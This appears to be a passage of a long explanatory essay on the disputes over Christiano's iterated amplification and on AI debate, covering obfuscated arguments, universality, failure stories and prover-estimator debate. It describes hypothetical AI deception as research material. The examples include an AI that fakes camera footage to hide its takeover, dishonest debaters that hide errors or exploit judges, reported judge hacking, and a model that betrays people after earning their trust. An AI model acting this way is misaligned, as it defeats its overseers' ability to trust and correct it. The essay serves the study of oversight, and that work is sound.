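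Dai received $5,000 for his post on learning corrigibility in small pieces and the discussion around it. Langlois received $3,000 for his argument about security amplification, and Saunders received $2,000 for clearly explaining a design constraint in a post that Christiano classed as a clarification of something already known. Christiano would have paid out the money anyway, so the awards do not show that he considered the approach refuted. He said the process had helped clarify his thinking and shown him where he could communicate better.

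One essay in the thread, which won nothing, followed his instructions quite literally. Its author granted that security amplification works, that the overseers make no mistakes, that someone has solved informed oversight, and that worst-case training prevents a sudden betrayal. The author then gave five reasons why the scheme would still not produce a corrigible agent:

- Experts could not supply enough training data in a reasonable time.
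- An error too subtle for the overseers to notice would spread through thousands of copies of the assistant.
- People's decisions draw on memories that the assistant cannot see, so it would learn the wrong reasons for them.
- The assistant would pick up corrigible behaviour without the concept behind it.
- Its rules of thumb about cause and effect would go out of date as the world changed.

The author argued from all five problems together and did not say whether fewer would be enough. A proponent could therefore answer the argument by fixing any one of them, and the shortage of data might be fixable just by spending more money.

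Another commenter expressed a worry about unfamiliar questions as a formula. Suppose each level of the scheme has to recognise the questions it cannot handle, and level i fails to do so with probability pᵢ. The chance that no level ever fails is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ), which stays above zero only if the sum of log(1 − pᵢ) converges. With a constant failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance falls to about 37 per cent after 100 levels and keeps falling. If the rate starts at 1 per cent and halves at each level, the chance never drops below about 98 per cent.

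Christiano replied that assistants in the scheme break a hard question into simpler pieces rather than handing it down whole to a weaker version. But he agreed that developers would need a guarantee about inputs they could not yet sample. He thought only irreversible failures mattered, and said that avoiding them "might well be the diciest part of the scheme". The commenter had identified a condition that would be fatal if it held, but nobody had values for the pᵢ.

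### One repair or every repair

Christiano wrote that a convincing argument had to establish "a universal quantifier over potential solutions to a possible problem". In other words, the critic had to show that no solution would work. Logicians write ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is". Let v be a version of iterated amplification and a be an adversary or situation that might defeat it. Then:

Christiano's hope: ∃v ∀a (v withstands a)

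A refutation: ∀v ∃a (a defeats v)

Christiano made the second half of the refutation easy by accepting arguments about strange situations and adversaries, since he wanted a scheme that people could know would work even on extremely pessimistic assumptions. The first half was much harder, because the critic had to cover versions that nobody had written down.

Cryptographers spare an attacker this work by fixing v in advance. The attack Dai made as an intern would not have met Christiano's standard, because the generator's inventor could still have repaired it by switching to an established algorithm.

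Yudkowsky's overall objection in March 2018 was that he could see no concrete setup, with one consistent setting of all its variables, in which the whole scheme worked. This covered only the versions he had been able to think of, so it did not imply that every version fails. Christiano believed there was a reasonable chance that some version would work but did not claim to have found it, so both could be right.

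Yudkowsky also complained that Christiano's replies tended to solve one difficulty by making others worse. For instance, giving the people in the tree more time would leave trainers with too few examples, and making the copies of people more exact would require a more dangerous learner. Yudkowsky doubted that any single version of the scheme could answer every objection, even if each objection had some version that answered it.

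Christiano did not accept the trade-off about copying, because he did not rely on exact copies. But to answer the general complaint, he would have had to specify values for all the variables and defend them together, which he did not do. Yudkowsky would have had to show that every such set of values fails somewhere, and he did not do so either.

### Dai's question

Dai asked how anyone could establish such a universal claim. A critic might state the problem formally and prove it has no solution, but a defender could then formalize the same informal problem in a different way that does have a solution. He asked Christiano for examples of arguments that had changed his mind.

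Christiano admitted he had been sloppy. He needed only an informal argument, not a rigorous one, that people would not find a way around the problem. He also did not literally mean every solution, "in the same way that cryptography isn't up against a literal universal quantifier". He accepted Dai's point about formal statements and doubted that a mathematical proof alone would convince anyone.

He did not spell out the comparison with cryptography. People trust a good cipher because skilled attackers have spent years failing to break it, even though no one has checked every possible attack. Critics could come to believe that a problem has no solution after many people had tried and failed to solve it, but a contest lasting a few weeks could not produce that kind of evidence. The burden was also reversed, because the designer in Christiano's contest needed only one repair and the critic had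 to worry about all of them, as a cipher's designer has to worry about every attack.

Christiano gave Dai three examples. The first was a comment by Dai that had ruled out some lines of argument about security amplification and forced Christiano to lower his goals, although he thought the scheme survived in a slightly different form. The second concerned Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and favours the shorter ones. Christiano wanted a version that harmful programs among the candidates could not hijack. Taylor had argued that fixes based on importance weights fail completely if a weight is even slightly wrong, which left Christiano very sceptical of them. The third was the set of arguments, by Taylor and others around MIRI, that had made him give up on large implicit ensembles.

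None of these arguments used heavy mathematics, as Christiano pointed out. Taylor's argument covered a whole family of repairs, including ones nobody had proposed, which shows that Christiano's standard could be met. But in all three cases, Christiano dropped or changed a part and kept the scheme. This is a sensible way to do research, though it makes the scheme as a whole very hard to refute. In August 2019, he told AI Impacts that he doubted the eventual algorithm would look anything like the pseudocode people could write for iterated amplification at the time.

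### Limits on cost

Christiano's most precise condition concerned *overhead*, the extra resources an aligned system needs compared with its unaligned equivalent. When a commenter asked how much overhead would doom the approach, he answered by describing how the overhead might grow. In the table, C is the amount of resources the unaligned system needs, and each formula is one example of the kind of growth he described.

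| Overhead | When C = 100 | When C = 10,000 | Christiano's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows more slowly than C, such as √C | A tenth of C | A hundredth of C | What he was aiming for |
| A constant multiple of C, such as 1 × C | Equal to C | Equal to C | Discouraging, and enough to win the prize |
| Grows faster than C, such as C^1.5 | 10 times C | 100 times C | Doom |

Christiano also cared about the size of the constant. He said in the contest thread that an overhead of 10 times relative to an unaligned system would not necessarily be fatal, but in his replies to Yudkowsky he called a tenfold slowdown almost totally doomed. Yudkowsky would have tolerated a slower system, up to a slowdown of something like 20 to 1.

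A critic could satisfy Christiano's condition by proving a lower limit on the overhead, or by measuring it in systems of different sizes. The 2018 toy experiments doubled the computation, an overhead of 1 × C, but such small tasks are weak evidence of how the overhead would grow. Measurements on large systems are still missing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Iterated amplification is one of these methods, which aim to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

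Christiano also said an entry would count if it identified a clear point at which his proposal "tops out", meaning it stops scaling to more capable systems. Much of his hope came from cases where the approach works only up to some level, but he would still be far more pessimistic about it if he became convinced such a limit existed.

### The test of the secure human

Christiano had told Dai that a problem was outside his scope if it would also arise with a human who was secure against manipulation. This human could be very smart, or could be a large group of people. If an AI built a second AI and lost control of it, that problem would be outside his scope, because a person could make the same mistake. A process inside the system that pursued its own aims would be within scope, because a secure human would not contain one.

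Armstrong's story of the billionaire shows how much Christiano's test excludes. The valet is human, and however honest he is, he has to choose which photograph album goes on top, so by this test the dilemma does not count against iterated amplification. Armstrong could answer that an AI would have far more influence over the billionaire than any valet, but the case would still be out of scope because Christiano's human can be as smart as necessary.

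Christiano applied the same reasoning to sources of information. If people received an AI design from aliens and built it, they might be in trouble whether or not they had solved alignment, so he thought someone should deal with that danger separately. He granted that this position did not fit his own definition of alignment, under which an AI that learns bad aims from a corrupt source is unaligned, and he said he should state the problem more carefully.

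Dai thought the exclusions went too far. In his view, people could reasonably expect an approach that aims to be competitive to match minor variations of itself, such as a version that divides tasks into larger pieces. He also said he had only a vague idea of what Christiano meant by excluding all failures of competence, and asked for a precise definition of the scope. The test helps sort clear cases, but no actual human is secure in the required sense, so applying it to a disputed case means guessing how an imaginary person would behave.

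### What Yudkowsky would have had to believe

Yudkowsky said he would start to take a practical interest in the scheme if he believed four things. First, developers would have to be able to build AIs that learn imperfect copies of people, and of groups of those copies, before some other AI ended the world. Second, the people's goodness would have to survive the imperfections. Third, the copies, working together, would have to be capable enough to perform a "pivotal act", a use of AI that ends the danger from other AI projects, while remaining aligned as a group. Fourth, developers would need either a powerful AI they could trust to do the copying or a way to get honest copies from many AIs they could not trust.

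He gave rough numbers for the last option. The method should work with about 100 trustworthy people, and he considered even that a huge demand. If someone could show how to organise untrustworthy people safely and get governments to run the project, the method could use millions of samples but not billions. He worried that arguing about governments would make the disagreement look political, and asked Christiano to address the technical conditions first. Christiano agreed that the disagreement was almost entirely technical, and said needing a million people would not be a dealbreaker.

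Yudkowsky gave these as conditions for being interested in the scheme, and did not say that meeting them would make him accept it. If Christiano met all the technical conditions with a plan that required a moderately utopian world government, Yudkowsky would have been surprised and wanted to refine the plan, but he would not have tried it. Christiano also rejected one of the conditions as a goal. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022), he called the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thought aligned AI systems could reduce the danger gradually, for example by speeding up alignment research and demonstrating the risk convincingly.

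Yudkowsky's four conditions all have to hold. If each had an 80 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all four holding would be 41 per cent. Christiano argued in the 2022 piece that hopes for alignment can also be alternatives, so success with any one may be enough. If there were three independent hopes with a 30 per cent chance each, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 66 per cent. Disproving one of those hopes would lower this to 51 per cent, whereas disproving one of Yudkowsky's conditions would lower the chance to zero. An objection that both men accepted could therefore affect their overall estimates very differently.

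In July 2018, Yudkowsky suggested another way to tell which of them was right. If ordinary training worked as Christiano supposed, he said, generative adversarial networks (GANs) would have pretty much worked the first time anyone tried them. A GAN trains one network to produce convincing fakes, such as images, and another to detect them. Christiano replied that GANs had worked the first time. Ian Goodfellow, who invented them, has said that he thought of the idea over drinks and had it running the same night.

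Christiano did not claim this as a victory, because he did not think it mattered much to his position. GANs were unstable, but in ways that people could have predicted on paper, and he would have been happy for alignment to go as well as GANs had. He could accept a lot of tinkering if the work did not grow in proportion to the cost of the AI project and developers could do it while scaling up their systems, rather than at the end. The prediction appeared to have come out in his favour, but it settled nothing because the two men had not agreed beforehand on what it would test.

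### The comparison with other approaches

At the end of his replies to Yudkowsky, Christiano called the objections legitimate difficulties and said he largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them. But he argued that other approaches faced them too. Researchers using any method would have to find out which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, prevent hidden processes from pursuing their own aims, and get a system to do only what was asked.

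MIRI was working on questions such as how an agent can trust the successors it builds, and how it should reason about mathematical facts it has not yet worked out. Christiano thought that answering these would help a little, but that concentrating on them amounted to procrastinating on the main difficulties, unless developers planned to do without large-scale machine learning. He considered doing without it a very serious handicap, and did not think it was obvious which was more promising, proving that P is not equal to NP or beating Google to advanced AI without it.

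Under this standard, an objection counts against iterated amplification only if some alternative avoids it. Cryptographers can call a cipher broken even if every other cipher is worse, and then decide separately which one to use. Yudkowsky's main conclusion was about whether the scheme works, and he thought it could not produce an aligned, powerful AI unless people already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano's comparison was about where researchers should put their effort, and the two were closer on that question. Yudkowsky recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. He said that he could not point to any MIRI paper that would align an AI either, and that a real attempt to solve even one of the difficulties was a large and unusual accomplishment.

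Langlois made a comparison less favourable to Christiano in the part of his entry that did not win. He did not think the scheme had a fatal flaw, but he could not see its advantage over other designs. If someone could prove that distillation preserves corrigibility, he argued, a similar proof should let developers put a person's corrigibility directly into a powerful agent, without the rounds in between. Another participant agreed that developers could skip amplification if they were able to train such an agent without starting from a more powerful one. But this participant understood distillation as starting with a powerful, corrigible system and only having to make it faster. Whether Langlois was right therefore depends on whether corrigibility is easier to preserve when a more capable overseer is available, as Christiano was counting on.

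Dai suggested that iterated amplification might do harm even if nobody refuted it. Plain reinforcement learning looks dangerous, which might discourage people from using it, but iterated amplification could look safe enough to deploy while still containing unsolved problems. Leaders facing a war or ruinous competition might dismiss those problems as esoteric. A slightly safer kind of AI could therefore increase the total risk by making people more willing to use it. Dai recognised that the same could be said of any safety research, but he thought MIRI's designs were less tempting because they were more obviously unusable without a strong theory. Dai thus saw the lack of a convincing safety argument as a danger in itself, while Christiano, in his contest, treated it as unfinished work.

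### Explanations for the lack of progress

One reader of the July 2018 comments thought Christiano and Yudkowsky were making some progress, but mostly through Christiano rejecting Yudkowsky's interpretations of his plan. The reader thought this was bound to be slow, because there are many more wrong interpretations than right ones, and asked why the two had not sat down together for a weekend. Another reader replied that the public discussion was more useful to everyone else, because if the two met in private and changed their minds, nobody else would be able to see why.

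Misunderstandings were common. Although Zhu had discussed the plan with Christiano many times before publishing his FAQ, earlier drafts contained serious errors that Christiano asked him to correct. Yudkowsky did not want to spend much time arguing with the FAQ until he knew whether Christiano endorsed it. Christiano did endorse it, apart from small differences in wording, but the disagreement continued.

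In the AI Impacts interview, Christiano gave another explanation. He said MIRI's researchers would call an approach doomed for deep reasons without identifying a clear obstruction, and that he perhaps had "a higher bar" for how well such reasons must be supported. They thought his proposals only moved the core difficulty from one place to another. He wanted to know how they had identified this core, and did not believe they had seen enough serious candidate solutions fail. He also said they had not engaged with even the clearest account of his hopes from two years before, but took responsibility for not having written a clearer one.

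The two sides also drew different conclusions from slow progress. Christiano said he inferred little about a problem's difficulty from his own first few failed attempts, because people often solve such problems after ten years of work. In his experience, most cleanly stated problems about algorithms are either impossible or not extremely hard. To someone who generalises from MIRI's early failures, the case against his approach looks much stronger than it did to him.

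Christiano returned to the question of evidence in a later exchange with Nate Soares of MIRI about a different proposal. He recommended working on the hardest concrete difficulties researchers could identify, and not becoming too pessimistic about an approach until they could see fairly concretely where it was stuck. A commenter objected that stating the problem concretely might itself be the hard part, in which case this method would fail automatically. Christiano answered that "concrete" did not have to mean "formal", and that he wanted examples of the difficulty and an explanation of how it makes particular approaches fail.

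A general argument against iterated amplification was likely to be too vague to persuade Christiano, while an argument against a particular version might just lead him to change that version. Unlike most objections, Taylor's argument about importance weights avoided both problems because it was concrete but applied to a whole family of fixes.

### Later statements

In the 2019 interview, Christiano also named some observations that would change his views about AI risk. One was an AI that behaves well to gain people's trust and then betrays them, despite modest efforts to prevent this. He also wanted to see how models behave in unfamiliar situations, and whether they learn things that simple overseers miss and then exploit that knowledge. These observations are easier to check than a claim about every possible repair, but he did not say how often he would have to see them, or how much each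 would count against iterated amplification in particular. He warned that his opinions varied more from day to day than they really changed, which would make it hard to tell when evidence had changed his mind.

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* partly responded to a long list of reasons for pessimism that Yudkowsky had published. Christiano agreed that no existing plan for aligning AI was particularly likely to work without a lot of iteration and modification. He also agreed that an AI trained on examples of someone trying to be nice would probably learn to imitate whatever process produced the examples, rather than develop a general habit of niceness. This is close to what Yudkowsky had said about distillation in 2018. But Christiano was still most optimistic about approaches in which the reward improves alongside the agent, which is the basic idea of iterated amplification.

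His complaint about Yudkowsky's reasoning had the same logical form as the terms of the prize. He wrote that critics judging whether a research project will succeed have to consider that future researchers will be able to choose the details that make it work. In his view, critics should at least address the strongest existing versions, which he said Yudkowsky had not done, and then ask whether their objections would still be hard to overcome once people knew more. He thought Yudkowsky was much quicker to assume that a future AI would find a way to cause trouble than that future researchers would find a way to stop it.

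The two sides still disagreed about whether experiments could settle the matter. Christiano accepted that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, the first time a failure would be irreversible. He accused Yudkowsky of often confusing this with the claim that people can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. If people can learn from them, Christiano could reasonably ask critics to wait for the results, but otherwise waiting is dangerous and people have to decide by argument alone.

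Yudkowsky doubted that developers could train powerful systems to imitate human thought, because too much of that thought is not outwardly visible. Christiano wrote that five years of progress in language models had moved him to roughly 50–50 odds that imitating human thought would be economically competitive when AI transforms the world. He could not tell whether this should count against Yudkowsky, and wished Yudkowsky would make some testable predictions.

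## Obfuscated arguments and later work that defined failure in advance

Christiano accepted one serious objection to his approach without a long dispute. He and Beth Barnes found it while testing AI debate, a method closely related to iterated amplification.

### Debate and its kinship with amplification

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue against each other. The agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judges which agent gave the most true and useful information. In the recursive form, one debater supports an answer with several subclaims, and the opponent picks one to dispute. They argue about that subclaim in the same way, until they reach something the judge can check directly.

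In a 2021 interview with Filan, Barnes described how amplification and debate are related. In amplification, a person passes every subtask to a trained assistant, while in debate two models each propose an answer and criticise the other's. If every claim rests on ten subclaims, a tree of claims six levels deep ends in a million small claims. Amplification trains a model to stand in for the whole tree, whereas a debate follows a single path down it. Both rely on people judging small pieces correctly, and on those pieces adding up to a reliable answer.

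In theory, debate lets a judge with little time correctly answer a question whose full justification would be far too long to read. The proof assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find a flaw in a false argument.

### The experiments with people

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) on tests in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. The judges had to pass a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that they could not solve the harder problems themselves.

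The researchers kept changing the rules because dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win. Some debaters used an ambiguous word and chose its meaning later, once they knew which would help, so the researchers let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that word. Other debaters could win by exaggerating their confidence. If a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99 per cent will look better than an honest opponent 98 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities instead of counting wins.

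They had no fix for the obfuscated argument, a long argument with a false conclusion in which nobody involved can find the faulty step. Both debaters may know the conclusion is false, but the honest one can only tell the judge that there is an error somewhere.

### Why the honest debater cannot find the error

Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, to illustrate the problem. Known methods cannot factor it in any reasonable time, but a computer can quickly show that it is not prime. The same kind of test works on small numbers. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13.

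Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. In a slightly simplified version of the example, this debater takes the range where the smaller factor could lie, splits it at some number X, and makes two subclaims, that there is no factor below X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these is false but would have to find the factor to know which. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen half again. Reaching the factor would take roughly a thousand correct guesses in a row.

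The honest debater also has an argument, a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater can reply that this proof, too, contains an error nobody has found. Every step the judge checks in the honest proof is correct, but so is almost every step the judge checks in the dishonest argument.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that an error in the primality proof would be easy to find, so failing to find one is good evidence that there is none, while failing to find a huge factor is not good evidence that no factor exists. But as far as they could tell, for every physics question they were studying, they could build an obfuscated argument that looked just like an honest one.

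They also gave a method for constructing such an argument. To defend a false conclusion, F, the dishonest debater picks a statement, A, that neither debater can settle and that is equally likely to be true or false. The dishonest debater claims that A is true and that A implies F. The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. The dishonest debater then defends each claim in the same way with a new statement, which gives four claims, then eight, with exactly one false each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and the honest debater can say only that each has a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. A judge who checked 100 of them at random would find the false one about one time in ten.

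The judge cannot reject every long argument, because honest arguments can be long and fragile too. Barnes and Christiano mapped parts of two honest arguments and had more than 20 steps in each before they were half finished. If an argument needs 60 steps, and the judge is 99 per cent sure of each one independently, the judge should be only about 55 per cent sure of the conclusion.

One reader suggested that the honest debater could argue that the opponent's whole argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but an expert who has worked through many physics problems may be suspicious only because this way of setting one up feels messy, which is hard to justify to someone without the same experience. Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments first and then quote from each other's. Barnes said this works, but only for arguments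 short enough to write out.

### How it compares with the objections of 2018

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate and amplification could verify any conclusion supported by an argument people could follow step by step, however long. They now called this hope "overly optimistic". They thought people could trust an argument only if it was small enough to search for errors, or robust enough that a few errors would not make its conclusion wrong, and they believed many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

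This objection came much closer to a cryptographic break than those of 2018. Debate had written rules, which gave critics a fixed scheme to attack. The procedure was meant to favour the right answer whenever a model could find it efficiently, and to do so with a manageable number of human judgements. The adversary was a dishonest debater no more capable than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano published examples and a method for making more. They also accepted the burden of finding a repair, whereas the 2018 prize had required critics to show that repairs would fail.

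The evidence was the weakest part. Barnes said that they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors in their arguments. Irving and others had raised part of the objection several years earlier, when they pointed out that good play might be computationally intractable for the debaters. Barnes and Christiano added that people could create this situation regularly, in ordinary language, without the judge noticing anything odd.

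They made the case against amplification much more briefly. In the comments, Barnes explained that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a division of the question that includes subquestions the model cannot answer. Without unpacking the whole tree, nobody can always tell whether it used such a division and got the wrong answer or used a good division and got the right one. She planned a separate post about this, but a reader who later looked for it could not find it.

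### Universality

In *Towards formalizing universality*, published in January 2019, Christiano had tried to define what amplification would need to achieve. A process can fool its overseer if it has information the overseer lacks, such as the existence of the transmitter hidden in the cube-solving program. He therefore asked whether an overseer could be at least as well informed as any process it might have to oversee.

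Let C be a computation, such as the training and use of a neural network, and let A be the system that oversees it. For any quantity X, write 𝔼¹[X] for A's estimate, 𝔼²[X] for the estimate we ascribe to C, and 𝔼[X] for our own. From our point of view, A's beliefs dominate C's if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded X and every sufficiently simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In other words, whatever we learn about what A and C believe, we expect X to be what we expect A to say it is. Suppose C proposes a design for a computer, and X is 1 if the design has a working back door and 0 if it does not. A puts the chance of a back door at 5 per cent, while C's behaviour suggests 90 per cent. If A dominates C, we should still say 5 per cent after hearing both. If C's estimate would change our minds, C may know something that A has missed.

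No single overseer can dominate every computation, because some computation will always be more sophisticated. Christiano therefore let the overseer, A[C], depend on the computation C that it has to dominate. A[C] can use slightly more computing power than C, and in practical versions it can also look inside C. The overseer is universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. Christiano believed the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH is universal.

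This gave critics a specific goal, to find a computation that HCH cannot match. Christiano suggested looking at cases where C searches through many programs, keeps one that has predicted past events well, and uses it to predict new ones. We might trust the program because of its record even if nobody can explain why it works. A universal overseer would have to work out everything the program's success implies about the world. Christiano was much more worried about such opaque programs than about agents that design new agents for reasons they can explain.

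Christiano said that parts of the definition were informal. We can interpret a chess program as trying to win or as trying to play like a person, and its beliefs differ under the two interpretations. A has to dominate the beliefs under any "reasonable" interpretation, and Christiano called the meaning of "reasonable" the biggest source of informality. One commenter objected that outputs alone do not determine what an agent believes, because the beliefs we infer depend on how rational we assume the agent to be. Christiano could reply that he did not need to choose between interpretations, since A had to dominate the beliefs under all of them, but he still had to decide which interpretations to admit.

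The definition also depends on whose beliefs 𝔼 represents. Another commenter pointed out that if we have just thought of a random number, A cannot dominate anything from our point of view unless it knows the number too. This is a problem for versions of the scheme in which each person sees only a small input, because those people lose any knowledge they can use only on large inputs, and so their tree is not universal from our point of view. Christiano considered judging the tree from a similarly limited point of view, which would be like proving that an AI looks safe to someone who knows little chemistry. He thought we should be fairly happy with such a proof, although a chemist might foresee an accident that the proof didn't cover. He expected to replace the definition before anyone had to rely on it.

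### One plausible story of failure

By 2021, Christiano rejected any algorithm he proposed if he could tell a single plausible story in which it was uncompetitive or produced an AI that strategically deceived people and resisted correction. He then looked for an algorithm that would not fail in that story.

Iterated amplification failed this test. In Christiano's story, an AI learns a model of the world from videos. The model also predicts things the cameras do not show, such as what code is running on a computer. The search that found this model was far too large to divide into questions for assistants, so an amplified overseer cannot reproduce it. Developers who refuse to use the model fall behind their rivals. If they use it, the AI may find a plan that takes control of the cameras and shows people convincing fake footage, and the overseer could not tell.

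Shah thought this was mostly a clearer version of what people had said years earlier about translation and flashes of insight, and asked what had changed. Christiano answered that he had probably always been able to tell a story about how iterated amplification might fail, but until mid-2017 he had thought something like it might work without too many big changes. He added that there was no clear line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm.

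The 2021 rule sets a lower standard for critics than the 2018 prize did, but each story of failure eliminates only one version, and the search for an algorithm then continues. Armstrong's story of a person who stops at the first pleasing plan could well have met the lower standard, but it would have eliminated only the versions that work that way. If Christiano ran out of algorithms, he planned to combine the stories into a general argument for why alignment might be impossible.

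One of Christiano's stories about a possible successor to amplification turned out to be impossible. It involved an AI that simulates the world atom by atom, and he realised that the simulated world would have to include the computer running the simulation. When he changed the story to use a less detailed model, the problem came back.

Later in 2021, Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center turned the procedure into a game in their report on eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to output information it has learned). A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a case in which it would fail.

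Shah objected that a breaker could always use the same story, in which the AI learns a rule that works in every situation the developers considered and fails in one they did not. Christiano said he would start with that story but would want to know what about the rule and the new situation made the AI kill people. He added details until the story contradicted something he knew or he was convinced the remaining details could be filled in. Shah accepted the method but did not think he could reproduce Christiano's judgements about when to stop.

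Others asked how implausible a failure story must be before a researcher can ignore it, and whether failing to think of one shows that none exists. Christiano thought these questions could wait until someone had an algorithm with no known failure story. He gave himself a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding such an algorithm and expected a lot of practical work to follow.

Christiano compared his method with the beginnings of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at formal definitions. A commenter asked why the comparison did not make him more pessimistic. Christiano replied that, in his experience, theorists can usually describe possible attacks on practical systems in advance, but people do not give security enough priority. His reply gives more reason to expect that breakers will find attacks than that builders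 will succeed.

### Making the prover find the error

Debate researchers went further towards formal definitions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an AI may be able to do a computation quickly even if it would be far too long to write out in steps a person can judge. Debaters therefore need to explore only part of the written-out version, which makes obfuscation possible.

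*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed who has to find the error. One AI, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this for several rounds, and in the last round the answer comes from human judgement. If the prover named the right direction, it gains in proportion to the estimator's error, and if it named the wrong one, it loses.

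Suppose the prover defends a false answer with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI knows which one. Under the old rules, an honest opponent had to pick the false subclaim and would usually fail. Now the estimator can give each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true and the answer a zero chance, because it expects one of the ten to be false. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and says that 90 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing.

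The main theorem has one part for honest provers and one for all provers. Let d be the depth of the argument, and let ρ measure how sensitive each conclusion is to errors in its subclaims. An honest prover that can answer every subclaim correctly, and whose argument is stable at level ρ, has an expected payoff of

at least 1/ρ^(d+1)

against any estimator. For every prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds its average payoff to

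at most Pr[the prover's answer is correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by doing more computation. Leaving η aside, a prover that is right 70 per cent of the time can expect at most 70 per cent of what an honest one is sure of. The limit on dishonest provers does not require a stable argument.

An argument is stable at level ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. If 600 out of 900 studies support a drug, about 150 of the 600, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with ten necessary steps, a 10 per cent chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to fail, so ρ is 10.

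ρ affects how long training takes, because developers need on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. Ignoring constant factors, six rounds require 64 debates if ρ is 2, 4,096 if it is 4, and a million if it is 10. A six-level tree with ten subclaims per claim also has a million small claims, so the new rules save nothing for the ten-step proof.

### Doubts about the theorem

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the difficulty as telling certain honest arguments from dishonest ones, and anyone can reject every argument that might be obfuscated to avoid being fooled. In the example of the ten subclaims, a dishonest estimator could give the same 90 per cent probabilities even when all ten are true, and the honest prover could gain only 0.1 by objecting. Brown-Cohen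 and colleagues accept that their protocol cannot tell true arguments from false ones when both are unstable, and that an honest prover with only unstable arguments will lose.

The estimator's computing requirements are another limit. The bound on its size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per claim. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but more than a billion for ten. The proof also constructs the estimator by a procedure that nobody can run, because each step requires the true answers. It shows that a good estimator exists and is not too large, but developers would still have to find one by training. The estimator in the proof can also use the prover's strategy, so the result may not help if the prover is a much stronger model whose reasoning the estimator cannot access.

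The original theorem contained an error. Chen, Li and Xun traced it to the definition of stability, which used conditional probabilities, and fixed it by using the probability of each subclaim separately. They joined as authors, and the corrected paper is dated July 2026. As with a faulty security proof in cryptography, the error did not show that the protocol was unsafe. Unlike in the disputes of 2018, nobody had to argue about whether the error was real.

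### From the theorem to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving sketched a debate-based safety case that combines theoretical and empirical evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see their theorem as contributing to the theoretical side, and write that the full sketch still "has a lot more holes to fill". For example, debaters might hide information in their choice of subclaims, and people might make systematic errors in the final judgement.

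A commenter on the protocol imagined judges who always find claims with a negative tone improbable. The prover could choose subclaims that exploit this, and the estimator would have to disagree with the judges or contradict itself. A defender answered that debate only speeds up a much larger process of human judgement, which a bias may spoil even without debate, but hoped that better rules could protect against some kinds of bias.

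These proposals make it much clearer what a critic would have to produce, but each still relies on some human judgement:

| Claim | What would break it | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| HCH is universal | A computation whose beliefs we would trust over those of a slightly larger HCH | Which beliefs a computation has, and from whose point of view to compare them |
| An algorithm passes Christiano's 2021 test | One plausible story in which it is uncompetitive or produces a deceptive AI | Whether the story is plausible |
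| The prover-estimator theorem holds | An error in the proof, or a counterexample that meets its assumptions | Whether real questions meet those assumptions |
| A system trained by debate is honest enough for its use | A prover that keeps winning with false answers against a well-trained estimator | Whether the final human judgements are right, and how many errors the use can tolerate |

The theorem also lets developers detect a failure in training, because an average prover payoff that stays below 1/ρ^(d+1) means training has not produced an honest prover with stable arguments. A high payoff is less informative, because a dishonest prover could also get one against a badly trained estimator. The title of a July 2026 research update reported "Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking" after reinforcement learning on debate games. If trained debaters become more accurate while also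 learning to exploit the judge, a safety case would need to show which effect dominates as they become more capable.

Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the questions without them will mostly be mathematical, in which case debaters could supply proofs for a computer to check and use debate for the rest. When they announced the protocol in 2025, they said that under their original definition, enough independent evidence guarantees a stable argument. But a judge who receives three pieces of evidence may not be able to tell whether they are independent.

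In one proposed test, debaters would argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. They could see the textbook's proof, but the judge could not. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue from experience about which proof a textbook would choose. Barnes wanted such experiments to use well-trained judges and to test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, not just whether it does somewhat better than a baseline.
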